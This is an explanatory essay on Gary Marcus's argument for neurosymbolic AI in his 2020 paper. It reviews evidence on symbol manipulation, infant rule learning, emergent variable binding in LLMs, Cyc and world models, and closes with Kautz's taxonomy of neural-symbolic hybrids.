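# Gary Marcus's case for neurosymbolic AI and his 2020 paper "The Next Decade in AI"

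## The 2020 paper and its argument for combining neural networks with symbols

Artificial intelligence research has long drawn on two families of methods, neural networks and symbol manipulation. A neural network is made of simple connected units. Each unit sums the signals it receives, weighted by the strength of each connection, and training adjusts those strengths until the network produces the right outputs for a set of examples. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, are very large neural networks that learn by predicting text. Symbol manipulation is how ordinary software works. A programmer defines an operation over a variable, such as y = x + 2, and the operation holds for every number x, including numbers nobody has tried. Researchers call a system that combines the two neurosymbolic, or hybrid.

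Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that standard neural networks need symbols. He turned this argument into a research program in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). Its goal is "robust" AI, which Marcus defines as intelligence that applies what it knows systematically and reliably to a wide range of problems, and carries what it learns from one setting to another, as one would expect of an ordinary adult. Such AI need not be superhuman. He contrasts it with systems that do one thing very well, such as play chess, but fail when the board changes size. He also contrasts it with "pointillistic" intelligence, which gets many cases right but fails on similar ones. For example, an image classifier may recognize school buses but miss one lying on its side on a snowy road.

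The program has four steps:

- a hybrid architecture, which joins large-scale learning to symbol manipulation;
- large-scale knowledge, much of it abstract and causal, and some of it innate, meaning that the system has it before learning starts;
- reasoning, which draws conclusions from that knowledge where a purely statistical system would look for similar past cases;
- cognitive models, which are internal, updatable records of entities, their properties, and events over time (Marcus later often writes "world models").

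The idea is much older than the paper. In 1992 Marcus, Steven Pinker and colleagues proposed that children learn the English past tense with two mechanisms: a rule that adds *-ed* to a verb stem, even if the child has never heard that verb in the past tense, and a memory resembling a neural network that stores irregular forms such as *sang*. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus developed this kind of thinking into a general hypothesis that successful models of intelligence will need operations over variables, structured representations (such as sentence trees) and separate records for individual people and things.

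The book also adopted a distinction from the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn between "eliminative" connectionists, who build networks that do not use symbol manipulation, and "implementational" connectionists, who build networks whose parts carry it out, roughly as transistors do in a computer. Marcus has always argued against the eliminative kind, but he accepts that a network can be intelligent because the brain is a network.

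### The network that cannot copy an odd number

The case for a hybrid architecture starts from a toy problem that Marcus first worked on in 1998. A network receives a four-digit binary number and must output the same number, so 1010 should produce 1010. It is trained only on even numbers, which all end in 0. The network is a multilayer perceptron, the most basic kind of deep network, with four input units, a layer of hidden units, and four output units, one per digit. After training, it can copy even numbers it has never seen, such as 1110 and 0110, but when given the odd number 1111, it typically outputs 1110.

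The cause lies in how backpropagation, the standard training procedure, changes the weights. Write $x_i$ for the inputs, $h_j$ for the activity of the hidden units, $y_k$ for the outputs and $t_k$ for the correct outputs. Let $w_{ji}$ be the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $j$, and $v_{kj}$ the weight from hidden unit $j$ to output $k$. After each example the weights change by

$$\Delta v_{kj} = -\eta\,\delta_k\,h_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta w_{ji} = -\eta\,\varepsilon_j\,x_i .$$

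Here $\eta$ is a small step size, $\delta_k$ is the error signal at output $k$ (positive when $y_k$ is higher than $t_k$), and $\varepsilon_j$ is the combined error signal that flows back to hidden unit $j$ from all the outputs.

If the last digit is 0 in every training example, then $x_4 = 0$, so the change $\Delta w_{j4}$ is always zero and the weights leading out of the last input keep their random initial values. Because $t_4 = 0$, the last output can only be too high. With hidden units whose activity lies between 0 and 1, each example therefore lowers the weights into that output, until it stays near 0 whatever the input. The errors on the other digits, $\delta_1$ to $\delta_3$, change the hidden layer but do not appear in the formula for $\Delta v_{4j}$, so each output's weights must be learned separately. When the input is 1111, the untrained weights slightly change the activity of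 the hidden units, but the last output remains near 0. Marcus reports that adding hidden units or hidden layers does not help. The formulas suggest that this is because neither addition transfers what is learned for one output to another.

A rule over a variable doesn't have this problem. In f(x) = x, one can bind x to 1111 or to a ten-digit number, and the operation returns that number. Marcus divides this machinery into variables, the instances they can stand for, the bindings that link a variable to an instance, and operations defined for every instance of a class. The operation works on new numbers because a programmer defines it independently of any training data.

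The training pairs in this example, however, fit the rule "copy the number" and the rule "copy the first three digits, then write 0" equally well. People still choose to copy the number, so the example shows a difference in inductive bias, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer one pattern over another that fits just as well. A network's bias depends on its wiring. If it applied one shared set of weights at every position, it would copy the last digit correctly, because training on the first three digits would set the weights for the fourth. Marcus grants that one can hack together any number of such fixes, and that results depend heavily on how one encodes the problem. But he claims that the same kind of failure is widespread, and cites a mathematics system that could add a string of ones up to a total of six but failed at seven.

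Marcus argues that symbolic systems lack a way to learn. They manipulate variables with operations, but this doesn't explain where the operations come from, and usually a person writes them. Deep learning has the opposite strength and weakness, which is his whole argument for combining the two. He slightly overstates the contrast, because some symbolic systems do learn. Inductive logic programming, which he mentions only in a footnote, learns with rules alone, and Microsoft Excel's Flash Fill feature, which he praises, infers small symbolic programs from examples. But neither has learned from messy data on a scale close to that of neural networks.

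### The evidence from infants

People's readiness to choose "copy the number" may mean that human minds manipulate symbols. To support this idea, Marcus has relied most on a study he published with three colleagues in 1999. Seven-month-old infants listened for two minutes to three-syllable strings that followed one pattern, either ABA (*ga ti ga*) or ABB (*ga ti ti*). They then heard strings made entirely of new syllables, some in the familiar pattern and some in the other. The researchers measured how long each infant looked toward the source of the sound.

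In the first experiment, 15 of 16 infants attended longer to the unfamiliar pattern, by 40% on average. A second experiment removed a possible phonetic clue, and 15 of 16 infants again showed the effect. A third compared AAB with ABB, which both contain an immediate repetition, and all 16 infants showed the effect. The authors argued that because the test syllables were new, statistics about particular syllables could not explain the results, and the infants must have learned a rule over variables. Other researchers soon reproduced the findings with neural networks, but the two sides never agreed on what those simulations proved.

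The finding now looks much weaker than in 2020. In *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, Rabagliati and colleagues pooled 63 experiments with 1,318 infants and found an average effect of about 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 to 1.19 in the original experiments. Infants were most likely to learn such patterns from meaningful stimuli, and there were signs that failed attempts had gone unpublished. In *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants*, Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022) closely repeated the study with the original recordings and 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories, and found no difference in looking time.

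The largest test, *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, September 2026), analyzed data from 650 infants aged 5 to 12 months at 30 laboratories, using new syllables chosen to be distinct in many languages. The data favored no effect over an effect by a factor of about 30, and 30 of the 31 samples showed no effect on their own. Age, exposure to several languages and the method of measuring attention made no difference.

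A null result in looking times does not prove that infants cannot learn the pattern, since they might learn it and show no preference. Visser and colleagues also allow that some unidentified property of their stimuli may have interfered. But they point out that an ability to handle any A and any B should not depend on the choice of syllables. The original study is now weaker evidence than Marcus took it to be in 2020, when he listed it among the most compelling evidence for symbol manipulation in human cognition.

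This mainly weakens the idea that the machinery for symbols is there from the start. Marcus has other evidence for his program, chiefly from adults, who extend the patterns of their language to foreign sounds they have never encountered and can plainly do algebra. He also says that AI could use symbols even if brains turned out not to. The perceptron's trouble with 1111 is unaffected, since it is a fact about perceptrons.

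### The overlap prediction and Bengio's bet

Marcus therefore predicts that robust AI systems will both learn at scale and have operations over variables, structured representations and records for individuals. He says this combination is necessary but far from sufficient. He compares the requirement to advising someone to write a web browser in a general-purpose programming language, which is true but of little help.

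It is not always obvious whether a system combines neural networks with symbol manipulation. OpenAI's robot hand for solving a Rubik's cube used a conventional symbolic algorithm to work out the moves, yet by Marcus's count the paper describing it used the word "neural" 13 times and never used "hybrid" or "symbolic". A trained network is harder to classify, because it may have learned to manipulate symbols without anyone designing or noticing it. Marcus proposes reverse-engineering a network that works and checking whether its parts map onto variables, instances, bindings and operations, in something like the sense in which chemistry maps onto physics. He would count a perfect mapping as a victory for both neural networks and symbol manipulation, whatever the network's designers intended, and no mapping at all as a defeat for symbol manipulation.

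Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, expressed a different view after he and Marcus debated in December 2019. Marcus quotes his bet that variants of deep learning can achieve the symbol-like computation that humans perform, but on "a substrate very different from GOFAI" (good old-fashioned AI, the rule-based programs of earlier decades). Bengio expected such networks to share human limits, such as managing only a few levels of recursion, but also to learn, handle uncertainty, and avoid the enormous searches that slow rule-based reasoning. Marcus bet that any robust system will have some mechanism for binding variables and for operating on them once bound.

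The two positions are closer than the tone of the debate suggests. A network that learned its own distributed way of binding variables would satisfy both men. They disagree about whether engineers must build in the mechanism, and whether a "symbol-like" one is good enough.

### Symbol-like mechanisms inside later networks

Marcus's paper used 2017 work by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni to show that language networks failed to extend abstract patterns to new words. In 2023 the same two researchers provided an early sign that training could do more than Marcus allowed. They got a network to do much better through meta-learning, training it on a long series of small tasks so that it learned how to pick up a new one from a few examples. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) report in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that even small networks trained this way infer and combine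 rules more as humans do, and match the variety of human answers, including mistakes, better than purely symbolic models do. The architecture had no added symbolic component, but Griffiths and colleagues stress that symbolic systems generate the data such networks train on, so symbols enter through the training tasks.

Good performance alone cannot decide the mapping test, which is about what goes on inside. Here the most direct evidence comes from Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave the open model Llama3-70B the infants' task in written form: two complete examples of an ABA or ABB pattern, built from arbitrary words or word fragments ("tokens"), and a third example with its last item missing. The model filled the gap correctly 95% of the time. The researchers then looked for the attention heads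 responsible, which are the components that move information from one position in a text to another. They found three kinds, working in sequence:

- symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, which turn each token into a code for its role, A or B, according to which other token it matches;
- symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, which predict the role that should come next;
- retrieval heads, in late layers, which fetch the token currently filling that role.

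Yang and colleagues gathered causal evidence by intervening on these heads. They took two contexts in which the same token played different roles and copied the heads' activity from one run into the other. The answer shifted toward the token that the other rule called for. When they disabled the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. Disabling low-scoring heads in the same layers had that effect only once almost all the heads were disabled.

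This is close to what Marcus asked for. Roles serve as variables and tokens as instances, and fetching the token that fills a role is what programmers call dereferencing a variable. The match is imperfect because the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads still contain some information about the particular tokens. Yang and colleagues therefore conclude that the model runs an approximate version of the procedure.

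Other work suggests the same. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) found that a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, could learn to bind and look up variables with no symbolic operations built in, by using its internal activity as an addressable memory. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) surveys earlier findings that language models commonly bind items by their order. For example, given a description of which fruit is in boxes A, B and C, a model links the second box to the second fruit through a code for "second" that is independent of both the box and the fruit.

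McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, examined the representations themselves. They started from a formula that Paul Smolensky, a co-author, had proposed in 1990 for writing symbol structures as lists of numbers. Each element, or filler, has a vector $f_i$, each position, or role, has a vector $r_i$, and the whole structure becomes

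$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b ,$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, thereby binding filler to role, and $W$ and $b$ merely reshape the result. McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the internal representations of seven LLMs. When they put the formula's output in place of a network's own representation, its behavior stayed largely the same. They could also edit a representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that "clever" belonged to the lawyer, and the network then behaved as if it had read that sentence. Marcus's 2020 paper had itself listed tensor products, the operation in this formula, as a formal system for representing variables and their bindings.

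To find out why the mechanisms arise, Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the ABA/ABB task. They measured the flip rate, which is how often swapping only the network's internal code for the role changes its answer to the one the opposite rule would give. The rate was near 0% with 200 training examples and 100% with 100,000 or more. It was 0% with a vocabulary of 50 tokens and close to 100% with 500 or more. Architecture mattered far less. Networks without features that seem suited to symbols still scored about 90% or more, and a multilayer perceptron with no attention reached 100% in every run, though it took about twice as many training steps as a transformer.

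Marcus used a perceptron to show that learning alone falls short, and Li and Webb tested the same class of network. In one experiment, they trained networks on tokens that had only ever filled role A or only role B, then reversed the roles. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the perceptron did worse the more such tokens there were, which is the failure Marcus described. With 10,000 tokens, it answered perfectly even when every token had been confined to one role. However, these tokens had all appeared in training, whereas the last input unit in Marcus's example was never active. Li and Webb's perceptron also encoded a token with the same vector at every position and in the output, while Marcus's had a separate unit for each digit and shared nothing between them. Marcus's network still fails on 1111, but that failure no longer shows that perceptrons as a class cannot acquire something like a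 variable.

### What is left of the two bets

Yang and colleagues argue that their result counts against the claim, which they trace to *The Algebraic Mind*, that networks need innate symbol-processing machinery for human-like abstraction. They also argue that it supports the older claim that such abstraction needs some form of symbol processing, whether innate or learned. Their reading seems right. The findings support Marcus's view of what a capable network computes and Bengio's view of how the network comes to compute it. They give little support to the engineering advice in step one, that designers should add symbolic machinery, because in these cases the networks acquired it through training.

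Marcus's reply concerns reliability. An operation over a variable was supposed to work for every instance, regardless of experience. A mechanism that leaks information about particular tokens, and that appears only after sufficiently varied training, doesn't guarantee this. Griffiths and colleagues, who are far more sympathetic to neural networks, acknowledge that changes in capitalization or spelling can still alter what LLMs do in unexpected ways. They add that people also follow rules imperfectly, which is a fair point about psychology but does little to reassure someone who wants robust AI.

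The mapping test may make Marcus's prediction impossible to refute. If a successful network contains something symbol-like, that counts in favor of symbols, and if researchers find nothing of the kind, perhaps they haven't looked hard enough. Marcus does name an outcome that would prove him wrong, but it requires that *none* of the network's parts map onto anything symbolic, and in a network with billions of weights a determined researcher will probably find something that does. He also doesn't say how close a match has to be, and Griffiths and colleagues note that the field still lacks an agreed account of when one kind of system implements another.

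Causal experiments make the test stricter than this suggests, because they can come out negative. As Li and Webb confined more tokens to a single role, the flip rate fell from 98% to near zero, while accuracy on familiar kinds of problem stayed close to its maximum. By this measure, the networks with flip rates near zero contained no symbolic mechanism, even though they worked. The prediction can therefore be stated in a form that a single clear counterexample would refute: no network will generalize far beyond its training distribution unless interventions of this sort reveal variables inside it.

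This version of the claim gives no guidance on how to build AI, but the 2020 paper was meant as advice. In it, Marcus wrote that transformers were unlikely to succeed unless supplemented. If mechanisms that arise in training count as symbol manipulation, an ordinary LLM may already be both neural and symbolic, and the prediction gives no reason to build anything else. If they don't count, a robust LLM with no added symbolic parts would refute the prediction. Marcus can defend either reading, but he can't use the first to explain away evidence against the second.

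## Knowledge, innate structure, reasoning and world models

The last three steps of Marcus's program concern how a hybrid system should use its symbols. He treats them as parts of a single cycle that many cognitive scientists see in people and animals. An organism perceives its surroundings, updates an internal model of them, reasons over that model using what it already knows, and acts. Video games run on a similar cycle. The game records each character's location, health and possessions, updates that record when the player presses a button, and uses it to work out what happens next. Marcus's central claim in 2020 was that AI will never be robust without something like this cycle.

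### The missing cookie

Suppose that at 12:00 a child is alone in a room with a closed jar containing a cookie. At 12:05 the jar is closed and the cookie is gone. Marcus points out that anyone can infer that the child opened the jar, removed the cookie, ate it and closed the jar.

To reach this conclusion, a system needs a record of three entities (the child, the jar and the cookie) and of their state at two times. It also needs general facts, most of which Marcus leaves unstated. A cookie doesn't move by itself and can't pass through the wall of a jar, so someone must have opened the jar, and only the child was there. That the child ate the cookie is a guess, because the cookie could be in the child's pocket. The system needs knowledge about children and cookies to judge that eating is more likely. With some knowledge of biology, it can also treat the child as a second container, which the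 cookie entered through the mouth.

The same facts settle the order of events only in part. If $a \prec b$ means that a happened before b, they give

$$a \prec b, \qquad b \prec c, \qquad b \prec d .$$

The child can't take a cookie out of a closed jar or eat it before taking it out, and if the child had closed the jar first, the cookie would still be inside. But the evidence doesn't show whether the child ate the cookie before or after closing the jar. A sound reasoner should therefore leave that order open, whereas a program that only produces one plausible story has to pick one.

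### Knowledge about containers

Marcus says that much of the knowledge behind such inferences must be abstract. If a bottle of liquid breaks, some of the liquid will probably escape, whatever the bottle's size or color, and people expect the same of a bottle of ball bearings. Much of this knowledge must also be causal, to support conclusions about what would happen if things were different. It must also allow for exceptions. Penguins are birds that can't fly, and "mosquitoes carry malaria" is worth knowing even though few mosquitoes do. Such facts are hard to collect from text because writers rarely state what readers already know.

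In 2017 Davis, Marcus and Frazier-Logue, in *Commonsense Reasoning about Containers using Radically Incomplete Information*, wrote out a small part of this knowledge in formal logic, as 72 axioms and 78 definitions. None of them mentions kettles, but the authors explain how such general principles cover one: with the lid on, the water in a tea kettle can only come out of the spout. The argument runs as follows:

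- Imagine a cork in the spout. The kettle, the lid and the cork together form a closed container, which the theory defines as something that completely surrounds a cavity.
- Objects move continuously, so water that leaves the cavity must cross this boundary somewhere.
- Two objects can't overlap, so the water can't cross at the kettle or the lid.
- It must therefore cross where the cork would be, which is the spout.

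The theory allows part of a boundary to be a region of empty space, so the cork doesn't have to exist. When Marcus gave the language model GPT-2 the start of the sentence about the kettle, one of its continuations listed three openings, including "the pot by the lid".

Davis and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical proofs, to verify five sample inferences. These don't include the kettle example, and the theory handles liquids poorly, but one inference closely resembles the cookie story. An object is inside a lidded box and a person is outside it. If the object is later somewhere else and the box hasn't moved, the lid must have moved in between. The proof works whatever the object is made of and whatever else happens in the room. A physics simulator is badly suited to this problem because it needs exact shapes and positions and runs forward in time, while the cookie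 question requires reasoning backward from the outcome.

This generality takes a lot of work. Proving that someone can drop a small object into an open container took 300 steps. Davis and colleagues estimated that writing 200,000 axioms would take about 250 person-years, and they called their theory "unimplemented, and untested". Zeng and Davis (2022), in *Physical Reasoning in an Open World*, later implemented a reasoner for a toy world of containers. The original proofs hold "whatever else happens" only because the theory describes an idealized world where objects never break. The axioms are abstract in the way Marcus wants, but they don't allow for exceptions such as a crack in a real kettle.

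### How much to build in

Nobody could write out all of common sense this way, and Marcus expects a system to learn most of what it knows. But he argues that it should start with frameworks for time, space and causality. The more a learner knows to begin with, the fewer hypotheses it has to consider. He cites the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who doubts that children could learn how objects behave if they couldn't already pick out objects from their surroundings.

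His main evidence from AI is convolution, which Yann LeCun built into a digit-recognition network in 1989. A convolutional layer applies one small set of weights at every position in an image, so a network that learns to detect a pen stroke in one corner can detect it anywhere. It also has far fewer weights to learn. Connecting every pixel of a 16-by-16 image to every unit of an equally large layer takes 256 × 256 = 65,536 weights, but a convolution with a 5-by-5 window has only 25. LeCun's network was more accurate than a simpler one without this structure.

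Marcus recounts that in their 2019 debate, Yoshua Bengio was happy to build in convolution because it takes only "three lines of code", but worried about adding priors that take more than a few bits to specify. Marcus replied that evolution is not held to that limit, since most of the genome is active in the developing brain, and that computers have gigabytes to spare. He thinks designers should look for the priors that help learning most, rather than try to use as few as possible.

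This answers a worry about size, but a prior can also be wrong. The container theory assumes that nobody cuts an object into pieces, so it fails for a cookie once someone takes a bite. Convolution is a safe prior because a pen stroke looks much the same wherever it appears. Its success shows that some built-in structure helps, but is weak evidence that richer assumptions about objects and causes would help too.

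### Cyc and Romeo and Juliet

The third step, reasoning, means a system doesn't have to store every fact. Once it has learned that all humans are mortal, it can apply this to Plato when needed. Marcus's best example is Cyc, a project Doug Lenat started in 1984 to express common sense in logic. Cyc now has more than 25 million axioms, according to *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a Scientific American feature first published in *Nature* in November 2025.

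Lenat demonstrated Cyc on *Romeo and Juliet*, in which Juliet takes a drug that makes her seem dead so that she won't have to marry Paris. Cyc had a timeline of the plot that listed what the characters did, knew, intended and expected at particular moments. It also had general facts, for example that a dead person doesn't have to marry anyone. It combined the two to draw a complex inference about the story, in a form people could inspect. Marcus considered this far beyond anything deep learning had produced by 2020. The timeline is the kind of model needed to understand the cookie story, but it also includes the characters' beliefs.

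However, engineers had done much of the work by translating the story into logic by hand, because Cyc had no vision and little ability to read. Marcus suspects that getting the right information to the reasoner is a bigger bottleneck than the reasoning itself. In 2023 he and Lenat asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date into Cyc's language. The result looked right at first, but in one of its statements the date was touching the object. GPT-3 was an early LLM, so this is weak evidence about later ones.

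Scientific American reports a more basic objection from the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling, who argues that rules make reasoning efficient but lose accuracy where exceptions are common. A rule that parents love their children, for instance, is wrong about some parents. She thinks Cyc's attempt to turn common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea". Marcus also insists that knowledge must allow for exceptions, so she is judging Cyc, his best example, by a standard he shares.

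### GPT-2's errors and the altered Breakout game

Cyc could reason over a model of a story but couldn't build one, and Marcus argued that the neural networks of 2020 could do neither. He told GPT-2 that he had dropped off his clothes at the dry cleaners and not yet picked them up, then asked where they were. It answered "at my mom's house". When he told it that there were six frogs on a log, then two left and three joined, it put the total at seventeen. Both answers were the right kind, a place and a number, but they were wrong. Marcus attributed the errors to GPT-2's lack of a record of individual things that it could update as the text went on.

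Marcus found the same weakness in game-playing networks. DeepMind's Atari system learned to play Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, at a superhuman level without any explicit record of where the paddle or the ball was. But in 2017 Kansky and colleagues showed that networks trained this way played drastically worse after small changes that a person would quickly adjust to, such as moving the paddle up a few pixels.

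Current LLMs routinely answer the dry-cleaning and frog questions that GPT-2 got wrong, and they can handle harder versions, such as keeping track of what each character in a story believes. Marcus wrote in 2020 that expecting cognitive models and reasoning to emerge from ever larger training sets was "like waiting for a miracle", but judged by behavior alone, much of this has happened.

### The Bitter Lesson

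This progress is roughly what Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), would have predicted. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power, chiefly search and learning, had beaten attempts to build in human knowledge over 70 years of AI research. Marcus replied that Sutton's examples, such as games and speech recognition, come from closed domains, while common sense is open-ended. Practice at Go does not prepare a system for the problem on Apollo 13, where people had to improvise a repair to an air filter before the astronauts ran out of air.

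The abilities of LLMs answer much of this reply. LLMs can converse on almost any subject, summarize unfamiliar stories and write software to order, all of which are open domains. Marcus claimed that sheer computing power in open domains gives results that are "invariably too pointillistic and spotty to be reliable". The results are now far less spotty, so general methods clearly work in open domains. This doesn't establish that they work reliably there, and reliability was always his main concern.

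It is less clear that LLMs vindicate Sutton. Nobody wrote their knowledge into them as rules, which fits his lesson, but they learned it from text people wrote. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) describes a talk in which he showed a video of an infant exploring its toys as an example of generating new knowledge through experience, which LLMs still can't do. But he also doubts the symbolic approach. He told *Nature* in 2025 that the bitter lesson "still applies to today's AI" and that adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element "is probably a mistake".

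The *Nature* feature gives Stockfish, the best chess program, as a counterexample because it pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of possible moves. But searching a tree is one of the general methods that Sutton recommends. He objects to hand-built knowledge, and a system can use symbols with very little of that, so his argument counts against Marcus's second step more than his first.

### Whether LLMs contain world models

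Marcus renewed his case in June 2025 in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, arguing that LLMs lack world models, which he says must be persistent, stable and updatable. ChatGPT could explain that a queen can't jump over a knight, then make that move in a game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's o3 to make illegal moves after only four and six moves. Marcus explains that an LLM can copy the opening from recorded games, but by the middle of a game there are billions of possible positions, so it needs a record of the board.

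This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly individual failures, and newer models have since replaced the ones he tested. An illegal move also shows only that a model's record of the board is unreliable, not that the model has none. Determining whether it has one requires examining its internal workings.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, did this with three open LLMs, the largest being Llama-3.1-405B. In one of their short stories, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla then fills another with coffee. The model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. If Bob and Carla can't see each other, it should answer "unknown" when asked what Bob believes is in Carla's container.

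The researchers found that the models bind these items by their order, as in the earlier example of fruit in boxes. At the word for each drink, a model stores the order codes of the matching character and container. When asked about Carla and her container, it uses their codes to find the code for "second drink", then uses that code to fetch the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues tested this account by copying internal activity from one story into another. In the original story, the first drink mentioned was beer and the answer was "coffee". In the other story, tea was both the first drink mentioned and the answer. Copying activity from the late layers of Llama-3-70B changed the original story's answer to "tea". Copying it from layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At that stage, then, the network held a pointer to the first drink and had not yet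 retrieved the word. In another experiment, they copied in activity from a sentence stating that one character can see the other, and the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink that the character would have seen.

This is a small cognitive model with entities, properties and beliefs, like Cyc's timeline, but nobody coded it by hand. It counts against Marcus's claim that LLMs never form proper world models of anything. However, the experiments used 80 stories that the models already answered correctly, so they show how an LLM succeeds but not how often. Each container in the stories is also filled only once, so they don't test whether a model can revise its record when something changes, as it must when the cookie disappears.

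Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts well has learned the laws behind what it predicts. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to give the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

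$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should find this easy, but its answers were poor. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers, and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. All five were nonsense. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which distance makes no difference. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led the same program to Newton's law every time.

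Like the Breakout players, this network did very well at the task it had trained on and failed when the task changed. Vafa and colleagues also tested the one exception that Marcus allows in his 2025 essay, a 2023 finding that a network trained on the board game Othello had a model of the board. They trained networks to predict Othello moves, then gave them many small new tasks in which the answer depended only on the state of the board. They measured how consistently each network gave the same answer for different sequences of moves that lead to the same board, with 0 for an uninformative network and 1 for a perfect one. The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, but one without Othello training scored 0.71. Four other kinds of network scored higher with the training than without it, though the best reached only 0.68. The trained networks tended to treat different boards as the same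 if they allowed the same legal moves, since predicting moves doesn't require telling those boards apart.

The main experiments used small networks that each learned a single domain, whereas LLMs are also trained on physics textbooks, so the result may not carry over to them. It also doesn't contradict the findings of Prakash and colleagues, because the two studies concern different steps of Marcus's program. Records of who has which drink belong to step four, while a law of gravity is the abstract, causal knowledge of step two, and a network may well have such records without having such a law. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier result that supports building in structure. A 2023 network did recover Newton's law of gravity from orbits, after its designers had built in his laws of motion.

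### What anyone has built

Several parts of steps two to four exist roughly as Marcus described them. Explicit, updatable models of small worlds go back at least to Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which kept track of a set of toy blocks in 1971. Cyc combines a reasoner with large-scale knowledge, and the container axioms are a sample of the frameworks Marcus wants to build in. But people wrote all of this knowledge by hand, and in 2020 Marcus knew of no system that could learn such axioms.

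Jiayuan Mao, a researcher who recently completed a doctorate with Kaelbling, has come closer to the whole cycle. In one of Mao's systems, a neural network recognizes objects in an image, such as a red rubber ball, and a symbolic program answers questions about how they are arranged. Mao says a pure neural network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on this task, while the hybrid needs a tenth as many. With 1% of the examples, the hybrid reaches 92%. A similar system guides a robot when it encounters unfamiliar objects while washing dishes or making tea.

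Marcus wanted much more than this. His system would read a story or watch a video, build an explicit model of the people and events in it, and reason over that model with broad and partly innate knowledge. No one appears to have built such a system. LLMs now do much of what he wanted it for, and can explain a missing cookie, but they were built in a way he advised against. Their internal records are also hard to use for anything else, because researchers have to uncover them by experiment. Marcus wanted models that a separate reasoner could read.

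## How neural and symbolic parts can be joined: Kautz's types and Garcez's research

Marcus wants a world model that a separate reasoner can read, but this is one of several ways to join a neural network to symbols. The usual classification of these ways comes from the computer scientist Henry Kautz. He presented it in "The Third AI Summer", a lecture he gave in February 2020, the month Marcus's paper appeared, and published in *AI Magazine* in 2022.

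### Kautz's six types

Kautz's notation puts the main system outside the brackets and the part it calls inside. Symbolic[Neuro] is a symbolic program that calls a neural network when needed, and Neuro[Symbolic] is a neural network that calls a symbolic program.

| Type | What goes in | Which part controls which | What comes out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. symbolic Neuro symbolic | Words or other symbols | The network does all the work | Symbols | Machine translation |
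| 2. Symbolic[Neuro] | A problem, such as a position in Go | A symbolic search calls the network to judge positions | A solution, such as a move | AlphaGo |
| 3. $\text{Neuro} \mid \text{Symbolic}$ | Raw data, such as an image, and a question | Neither; the network turns the data into symbols and passes them to a reasoner | The reasoner's answer | Mao's system for questions about images |
| 4. Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro | Problems like those in its training data | A symbolic program supplies the training data, then the network works alone | The network's answer | A network that learned to solve integrals |
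| 5. $\text{Neuro}_{\text{Symbolic}}$ | Data, with logical rules during training | The rules shape the network, which then works alone | Predictions that tend to obey the rules | Logic Tensor Networks |
| 6. Neuro[Symbolic] | A problem that needs exact reasoning | The network calls on symbolic reasoning inside it | A reasoned answer | None complete in 2020 |

Type 1 includes any network that reads and writes symbols, so every chatbot qualifies. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), who have long worked on combining neural and symbolic AI, concede in *Neurosymbolic AI: The 3rd Wave* that some would call it a stretch to count Type 1 as neurosymbolic. In a later article, also called *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez (2025) rejects the idea because having symbols as input and output doesn't make an LLM neurosymbolic. Only this stricter view is useful for judging Marcus's program, because if Type 1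 counted, every LLM would already be the hybrid he says the field needs.

Versions of the scheme differ. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey based on the same lecture, lists five categories, and d'Avila Garcez and Lamb widen Type 4 to include networks whose starting weights encode rules. Many systems, including AlphaGeometry, also fit several types. An LLM is Type 1 when it translates a sentence, is also Type 4 if a program generated some of its training problems, and begins to resemble Type 6 when it writes and runs code. Kautz's later work goes in that direction, and the University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page describes it as giving LLMs formal reasoning tools. But according to d'Avila Garcez and Lamb's account of the lecture, Type 6 meant true symbolic reasoning inside a neural engine, which is much more than access to a tool such as a calculator.

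### Translating logic into weights

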